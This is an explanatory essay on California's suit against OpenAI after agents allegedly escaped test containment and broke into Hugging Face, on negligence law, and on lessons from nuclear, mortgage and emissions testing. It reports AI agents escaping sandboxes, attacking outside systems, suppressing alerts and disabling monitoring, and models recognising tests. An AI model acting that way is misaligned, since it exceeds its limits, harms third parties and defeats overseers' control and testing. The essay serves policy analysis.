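Bonta filed his suit on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court against the company OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit that oversees it, the OpenAI Foundation. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from conduct he calls risky, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet tested Bonta's factual allegations.

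The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. "Fraudulent" is unusually broad here. The state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on it.

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from escaping and causing damage. He alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that it continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

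The allegation is strong if OpenAI promised constant oversight of its tests but, as the anonymous employee said, did not monitor them by default. Much will depend on the exact wording of each promise. OpenAI could argue that its statements about monitoring referred to its staff's ordinary use of agents, not to evaluations. It could also argue that phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" are too vague to mislead anybody.

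The second claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance is something harmful that affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons", and a public official can ask a court to stop it. The traditional examples are physical, like a factory that fouls a river. States have tried to extend the idea to dangerous products, with mixed success. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim over opioids.

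The attack on Hugging Face ended in July, so a judge may ask what is left to stop. This is probably why California Attorney General Bonta alleges a continuing danger. He describes further attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases with health information, and alleges that the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those incidents may have been minor, since OpenAI wrote in September that the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe activity of its kind that it had identified. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information about the incidents.

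### OpenAI's warnings as evidence against it

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

Those warnings show that OpenAI knew about the general danger, but not that it knew its test environment might fail. The more important allegation on that point is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already got out and were misusing other companies' resources. Some public evidence supports this allegation. OpenAI has acknowledged irregular activity in May, and the employee who spoke to Booth said related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

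Bonta also cites later publications. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Boone. Both are relevant to whether the danger continues and whether a court should order changes, but neither can show what OpenAI knew in July.

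OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions, and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of their models getting into other organisations' systems, so OpenAI is right that the problem is common. That is a fair reason to regulate the whole industry, but it does not refute the allegation that OpenAI promised the public more than it delivered.

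### Whether the suit uses SB 53

The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part in the case, because a breach of almost any other statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. If the state argued that OpenAI had broken its published safety framework, it could present the breach as an unlawful practice.

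The older Unfair Competition Law has advantages for the state. It has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception for false statements, and it applies to a promise in a blog post as much as to one in a compliance document. Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated their legal frameworks from their voluntary policies, but that gives them little protection against a claim that a voluntary policy misled people.

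The penalties can also be larger. The maximum under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about surgical mesh.

Bonta may also be able to draw on the safety commitments that he and Delaware's Attorney General obtained from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, argues that those commitments cover the decisions OpenAI made in July, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing after a failure.

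### The nonprofits' suit and the federal investigation

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued five AI developers. Suing several companies avoids the complaint that one is being singled out, but private plaintiffs usually have to prove more than a state does. If a nonprofit brought Bonta's two claims in California, it would have to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and that the nuisance harmed it in a different way from the rest of the public. Hugging Face could probably show both, but Delangue has said he is not suing. He instead asked OpenAI for complete records of the models' activity and $100 million in computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

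The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It is using its general power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which resembles California's. It has long used this power against companies that promised better data security than they had. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Deception may be easier to prove, because the FTC can compare a company's public claims with the internal documents it has demanded.

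### How a safety test can count in court

Suppose an extortionist uses the model made by Tarn, the imaginary developer, to shut off a city's water, and the city sues. Tarn's test record shows three successes in 50 attempts, below the company's threshold.

Tarn would offer the record as evidence of care, because it foresaw the danger, tested for it before release and followed its own rule. The city would use the same record to argue that Tarn was careless, because its staff spent only one week on the test and nobody checked whether the 10% threshold was sensible. Florida has already used a test in this way, in a suit it filed in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. The state alleged that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against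 OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

The record is also evidence of what Tarn knew. After three successes, Tarn can't claim that nobody could have expected its model to stop a pump. If the model had failed all 50 times, Tarn could more credibly say it did not know the model could do this. The city would then argue that Tarn should have known, and would ask what a competent tester would have found with better tools and more time.

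Finally, the record can show that a promise was misleading. Tarn's record would show this if the company had announced that its model could not help anyone attack a water company. A state could sue over that statement even if no extortionist had ever used the model, because misleading the public is itself the wrong.

The July incident adds a complication because the test itself caused the harm. Testing a model's full ability requires removing its safeguards, so the California Attorney General's criticism of OpenAI for deliberately doing this during experiments is weak on its own. His stronger point is that OpenAI allegedly did so without adequate containment or monitoring. Researchers are expected to handle live viruses in a secure laboratory, and a court could apply the same reasoning to a model without safeguards.

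### Why following the rules is not a full defence

If the city sued Tarn for negligence, Tarn usually could not defeat the claim just by showing that it had complied with SB 53 or had tested as thoroughly as its competitors.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, treats compliance with a relevant statute as evidence that a company was not negligent. A jury may still find that a reasonable company would have taken further precautions, since statutes often set minimums and legislators can't foresee every situation. The *Restatement* treats compliance with industry custom the same way. There are exceptions, such as when the extra precaution would itself have broken a statute or when a federal law overrides state injury claims.

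Compliance with a statute is more persuasive when the statute covers the precaution in dispute. SB 53 prescribes no tests, so complying with it would be weak evidence that Tarn tested well enough. Evidence that Tarn had met the EU code's requirements on elicitation and testing time would help Tarn more, even in an American court, because those requirements cover the quality of testing.

The classic case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their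 omission".

In a negligence case, a plaintiff could raise this objection to OpenAI's reply that every major lab faces the same challenge. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that these plants often cut high-risk systems off physically from the internet and that technology companies have a much looser idea of what is safe. The plaintiff could call an expert like her to testify that a better precaution was available. But the radios in *The T.J. Hooper* were cheap and plainly would have helped, whereas it is much less clear what would reliably contain a highly capable model. OpenAI's employee told Booth that nobody can close every gap a creative AI might find. If that is true, the reasonable precaution may be to postpone the test.

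Hand later expressed the choice as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

For a precaution that only reduces the risk, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose Tarn could monitor its tests day and night for $2 million a year, and that this would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million water outage from 5% to 1%. The monitoring would prevent $4 million of expected harm a year, so Tarn would be negligent to go without it. If the chance without monitoring were only 2%, monitoring would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, and Tarn could reasonably decide against it.

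Courts seldom do this calculation literally, but the example shows why both sides would dispute the test results. Tarn's estimate of the probability would come largely from its own tests, and the city could argue that the estimate was too low because Tarn had tested half-heartedly.

### Whether lawsuits discourage testing and candour

Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own warnings, incident reports and research. A company that had published none of this would have been harder to sue. Arnold and Llerena raised this concern in July, writing that while reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose information face more scrutiny than those that don't. At that time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment, according to KQED, which noted that the others might have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

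Lawsuits are unlikely to make companies stop testing. A developer that released a powerful model untested would look careless to a jury, and not knowing about a danger is a poor defence if a reasonable company would have checked for it. The EU's code also requires tests, even if a company's American lawyers advise against them.

The lawsuits are likely to have a greater effect on what companies write down and publish. A cautious lawyer might tell staff to discuss failures by telephone, have outside counsel run investigations to keep the findings confidential, and replace "we monitor every test" with "we take monitoring seriously". The limits OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood Research are consistent with such caution, although there is no public evidence that fear of lawsuits motivated them.

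Some of this pressure is useful. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight that it did not provide, the public is better off without the promise. A company can also protect itself by making accurate, specific statements, such as "we monitor tests during working hours". But the law should not make it safer to hide a failure than to report it.

American law has partial solutions. California does not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so OpenAI should be able to strengthen its safeguards without the changes being used as proof that the old ones were negligent. The rule does not clearly protect a report explaining what went wrong. For aviation, federal law goes further and bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident from evidence in lawsuits for damages, though the facts its investigators gather are generally admissible.

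A similar rule for AI could protect the analysis in a mandatory incident report and leave the underlying logs and test results available to courts. Victims could still prove their cases, and engineers could write frankly about causes. The rule should not protect a company's public promises, because people rely on those. It would work only if reporting were mandatory for incidents like the one in July, because otherwise a company could still avoid the risk of a lawsuit by telling nobody.

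## Worst-case tests in nuclear power, mortgage finance and car emissions

The AI safety laws are too new to show how a legal test holds up over decades, but other industries have used such tests for much longer. Nuclear plants, two American mortgage companies and many carmakers kept passing their tests while a danger grew or went unnoticed. Some tests in these industries worked well, and regulators changed several that did not.

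### The chosen worst case

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the first American nuclear regulator, could not melt down a reactor to test whether nearby residents would be safe, so it asked whether a plant could cope with a set of *design-basis accidents*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC, defines these in *Design-basis accident* as imagined accidents that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public.

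According to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), a reactor's designer identified events that could plausibly start a disaster, such as a burst cooling pipe or a loss of outside electricity, and the Atomic Energy Commission required the design to cope with them. Designers could ignore events that were possible but not "credible", such as a meteor strike.

Such a test is easy to audit, because an engineer can calculate whether the backup pumps are big enough for a burst pipe. But it doesn't measure the probability of accidents that nobody put on the list. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes two decades of failed attempts to estimate such probabilities. In the 1960s, a contractor with little operating data could say only that the chance of a major accident was at most one in 500 per year of reactor operation, which would allow an average of two accidents a year in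 a fleet of 1,000 reactors. General Electric later put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine fault at less than one in 400 trillion, while other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

The AEC's staff informally aimed to limit each kind of accident to at most one in ten million years of reactor operation. Wellock points out that nobody could verify this without generations of experience. If reactors run for a total of *n* years without an accident, the true yearly rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. Verifying the goal would therefore take 30 million accident-free years of operation, or 30,000 years for 1,000 reactors.

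*Probabilistic risk assessment* avoids some of this wait by breaking an accident into smaller failures that engineers can count. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the plant loses all power 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that one power cut in a thousand comes with a flood that ruins both generators. That adds 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 times a year, so analysts who didn't think of the flood would underestimate the rate of total power loss by a factor of 11.

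Hoping to reassure the public, the AEC hired the engineer Norman Rasmussen in 1972 to do the first full assessment of this kind. Its leaders expected a meltdown probability of about one in a million. The 1974 draft estimated it at one in 17,000 and attributed most of the risk to small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once. The dramatic accidents that designers had planned for contributed much less.

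Critics found serious errors in the calculations, and in 1979 the NRC disavowed the study's summary because it hid how uncertain the numbers were. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that two months later, a small leak and operators' mistakes destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had identified the right weaknesses, even though its probabilities were unreliable. The NRC formally endorsed the method in 1995 and now uses it alongside design-basis accidents.

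### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

Designers also have to choose worst cases for natural hazards, such as the earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes and floods listed in the NRC's *Design-basis phenomena*. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi in Japan based their worst-case tsunami on the historical record. The highest wave recorded for that stretch of coast was 3.1 metres, at a nearby port after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the lack of data on tsunamis from closer earthquakes was taken as support for the 3.1-metre figure. This is the same mistake as treating an AI model's failure in a short test as proof that it lacks an ability.

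| Estimate or event | Height of the water |
|---|---|
| Original design | 3.1 m |
| Reassessment by the plant's operator, 2009 | 6.1 m |
| Operator's trial calculation, between 2007 and 2009 | About 15 m |
| Tsunami of 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m |

The operator, TEPCO, responded to the 6.1-metre estimate by raising some pump motors. Its trial calculation used a newer method, which assumed a large earthquake could happen just off the Fukushima coast even though none was on record there. TEPCO and the regulator wanted further study, and a professional society was still reviewing the method when the tsunami came. In the meantime, TEPCO took no extra precautions and the regulator did not demand any.

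The seawall at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant could stop a tsunami of up to 5.5 metres, and it held back the first wave. The second flooded the site and left only one of 13 emergency generators running. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

TEPCO had a valid permit, and Japanese law did not require it to reassess the tsunami risk. Since 2003 the law had required a safety review every ten years, but it did not require TEPCO to reassess natural hazards in that review. The plant's probabilistic assessments left out flooding, even though in 1991 a leaking pipe had let water into a room with emergency power equipment.

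The plant did much better against the earthquake itself. The ground shook harder than the designers had assumed, but the IAEA found no sign of notable damage to safety equipment. Engineers had built in large margins for earthquakes and much smaller ones for floods. A large margin can make up for a badly chosen scenario, so the AI Office has good reason to look closely at the margins that the EU's code leaves to companies.

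Japan created a new nuclear regulator in 2012. Its rules, in force since 2013, made companies reconsider the risks from earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanic eruptions, tornadoes and forest fires. They also required equipment for accidents worse than the plants were designed to handle. After each reactor's periodic inspections, companies must now reassess its safety, including its safety margins and the probabilities of accidents. Other countries checked their plants against extreme natural hazards.

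These reforms deal with outdated scenarios better than with slow reactions to bad news. Suppose an engineer at Tarn, the imaginary AI developer, tries new software tools and the model stops the pumps in half of its attempts, compared with 6% in the official test. The EU's code would probably require Tarn to review its framework, but Tarn could still spend months studying whether the new tools were realistic, as TEPCO did with its new method. A better rule would require temporary safeguards until the study was finished.

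### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

By June 2008, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. A 1992 law had created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to design a *stress test*, a calculation of whether a company would survive a severe downturn. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, call the result "a spectacular failure".

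Congress set much of the scenario. Each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions, plus 30% for management and operational risks. The law specified how far interest rates would rise or fall, and required OFHEO to base loan losses on the worst any sizeable region had experienced. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. For house prices, it used the record of that part of the country from 1984 to 1993, which included an 11% fall.

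OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test, which came into force in 2002. A company that passed had met its risk-based capital requirement. Both companies passed in all 24 quarters up to June 2008, by wide margins on the figures they reported at the time. In a 2002 paper for Fannie Mae, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company that met the standard was "effectively zero". In September 2008 the government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them. They eventually needed $187.5 billion of public money.

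The test relied on a statistical model that predicted how many borrowers would default. OFHEO had fitted it to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. In the older data, borrowers with a deposit of less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those with a deposit of at least 40%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. The model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, but the actual rate was 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

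Frame and colleagues then reran the test on the companies' most common type of loan, with a newer model and a harsher scenario. The table shows when estimated losses would first have exceeded the legal minimum capital for such guarantees.

| Model | House prices | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's scenario | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Refitted every quarter | OFHEO's scenario | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
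| Refitted, with additions such as credit scores and local unemployment | Actual fall of about 18% | Second half of 2006 |

The original model gave its warning in the same quarter that the companies failed. Refitting it with data available at the time would have given the warning three quarters earlier. The last row is less fair to OFHEO because it uses a house-price crash that almost nobody expected. Frame and colleagues also accept that a test can be too severe, since protecting a company from every possible crash may cost more than it is worth. But they criticise OFHEO for assuming that prices would rise slightly for the first two and a half years of the hypothetical crisis.

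Even the best version of the test warned late because it covered only loans the companies already had. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Government auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave future loans out because any assumption about them would be speculative. AI developers face the same difficulty when they have to allow for tools that users will attach to a model after its release. Leaving the tools out simplifies the calculation but assumes that nobody will build them.

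OFHEO's openness made the model harder to update. The law required that anyone with the data could reproduce the test, so OFHEO published every equation and number. Any material change would have required another slow public procedure. The companies could also work out their results in advance and take on risks that the model did not capture. Frame and colleagues conclude that this turned the test into "a compliance exercise".

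They also suspect political influence. The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its yearly budget. This explanation is plausible but harder to prove than the model's errors.

Some of the early passes were also wrong because they relied on incorrect accounts. In 2005 OFHEO forced Fannie Mae to correct its accounts, and the new figures put its capital below a separate legal minimum in 2002 and 2003. For 2003, they also left almost no margin on the stress test. An auditor who checked only the stress-test model would have missed the accounting errors.

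### Bank tests that change every year

Roland (2015) reports in *US stress tests of Fannie, Freddie 'spectacular failure,' Fed finds* that a research director at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York said in June 2015 that this failure held lessons for bank stress tests. The bank tests began in 2009, during the financial crisis, with the 19 largest American banking groups. Frame and colleagues report that people widely considered the results credible and became less uncertain about which banks were sound.

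The Treasury had made honesty easier by offering capital to any bank that fell short and could not raise the money privately, so supervisors could report a shortfall without destroying the bank. Holden Karnofsky described the opposite situation at Anthropic, where admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company. Regulators may get more honest results from AI developers if a failed test leads to stricter safeguards and a clear way to resume work, rather than straight to a ban.

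The Federal Reserve has run the test every year since, with new scenarios each time. It normally publishes them in February and applies them to the loans and investments that banks held at the end of December, so a bank can't rearrange its business to suit the scenario. An AI regulator could similarly tell Tarn months ahead that it would test attacks on water systems, have Tarn submit a fixed version of its model, and only then reveal the practice network.

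New scenarios can still omit the danger that causes a bank to fail. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve had not yet stress-tested the bank, and the Fed's recent severe scenarios had assumed falling rates.

Banks have long complained that a test they can't see in advance is unfair, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on its scenarios. Outsiders could then find mistakes in the models, but the Federal Reserve would need to keep changing the models after publication, which OFHEO did not do with its own.

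### Passing in the laboratory

Carmakers in the EU must test a new type of car before selling it. Regulators wrote the laboratory procedure, manufacturers knew every detail of it, and the results became the car's official figures for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared those figures with emissions in ordinary driving. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), which used data from about 1.3 million vehicles, found that new cars emitted about 8% more than their official figures in 2001 and 39% more in 2017. The 2016 edition found that the gap had more than doubled between 2009 and 2015.

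From 2001 to 2017, the average official figure fell from 170 to 119 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, a drop of 51 grams. Adding the gap back gives on-road figures of 183.6 and 165.4 grams, a drop of only 18.2. Nearly two-thirds of the official improvement therefore did not occur on the road, which agrees with the estimate in the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising*.

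Manufacturers caused only part of the gap. The review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* also points to driving style and traffic, and estimates that leeway in the official procedure contributed between 10 and 20%. But driving habits probably changed too slowly to explain the nearly fivefold rise, so some of the rise likely came from manufacturers getting better at the test.

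The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory procedure in September 2017. The ICCT expected it to halve the gap between official and real-world figures but warned of new loopholes, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). Both predictions were about right. The European Commission reported in 2024 that fuel meters in cars first registered in 2021 showed a gap of about 24% for petrol cars and 18% for diesels. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because owners charged them less often than the procedure assumed.

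Laboratory tests can match real-world driving more closely than this. The ICCT found that the fuel figures American buyers saw were close to what drivers got on the road, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*.

The United States had a different problem, deliberate cheating. Manufacturers and importers must certify that their cars meet the emission limits, and every car on sale needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen obtained certificates for diesel cars with software that detected the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn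 About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reported that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars.

The official test did not expose the affected Volkswagen models, which went back to 2009. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, raised questions about the cars' emissions on the road, and regulators then found the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA told all manufacturers that it was adding checks for such software to its tests (The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015)).

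The Volkswagen case is the clearest evidence of the value of road measurements, because the same cars passed in the laboratory and failed badly outside it. By 2017 the EU also had legal limits on air pollutants in road tests. The effect of those limits on new cars' emissions is harder to isolate, because the laboratory procedure and exhaust technology were changing at the same time.

AI models can also recognise a test, without anyone having to write software for it. A ban modelled on the American one would catch a developer that trained its model to behave better during tests, but not one whose model had learned to recognise tests by itself. Road tests are also hard to copy. A regulator can safely measure a car's exhaust on a public road, but it can't let an AI model attack a real water company. The nearest equivalent is to monitor models in ordinary use, which reveals little about abilities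 that ordinary users never ask for.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Regulators in the older industries had far more data than AI regulators have. Rasmussen could use records of failed pumps and valves, and OFHEO had data on two decades of mortgages. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has comparable records, and a numerical limit on the harm from AI would have even less support than the AEC's goal of one accident in ten million years.

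But OFHEO and TEPCO both failed to use data that were available to them. OFHEO could have refitted its model every quarter, and TEPCO knew that earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck elsewhere around the Pacific.

Nuclear and car engineers can also rely on physics. TEPCO could calculate how high the water would rise after an earthquake that had never happened. Its answer came so close partly by luck, since it assumed a magnitude of 8.3 and the actual earthquake, at 9.0, released about 11 times as much energy. Even so, the calculation correctly showed that the sea could flood the main buildings. AI researchers have no theory with which to predict, from a model's design and training, whether it will be able to attack a water company, so they have to build the model and test it. Mortgage finance is closer to AI in this respect, because no law of physics determines when people stop paying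 their loans.

The largest difference between these cases and AI is the speed of change. The coast at Fukushima barely changed between the plant's design and the disaster, although scientists' understanding of it did, and TEPCO had at least two years to act on its trial calculation. OFHEO's model became badly wrong within about five years of coming into force. AI models saturated the *Cybench* security puzzles in 18 months, so six such benchmarks could have been saturated in turn in the time OFHEO took to write its test. A review every ten years, like Japan's, would be far too slow for AI.

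Carmakers and lenders adjust to the tests they face, and AI developers can too, whereas a tsunami does not respond to the height of a seawall. An AI regulator can therefore safely copy the nuclear industry's wide margins, but not its practice of announcing the exact worst case in advance.
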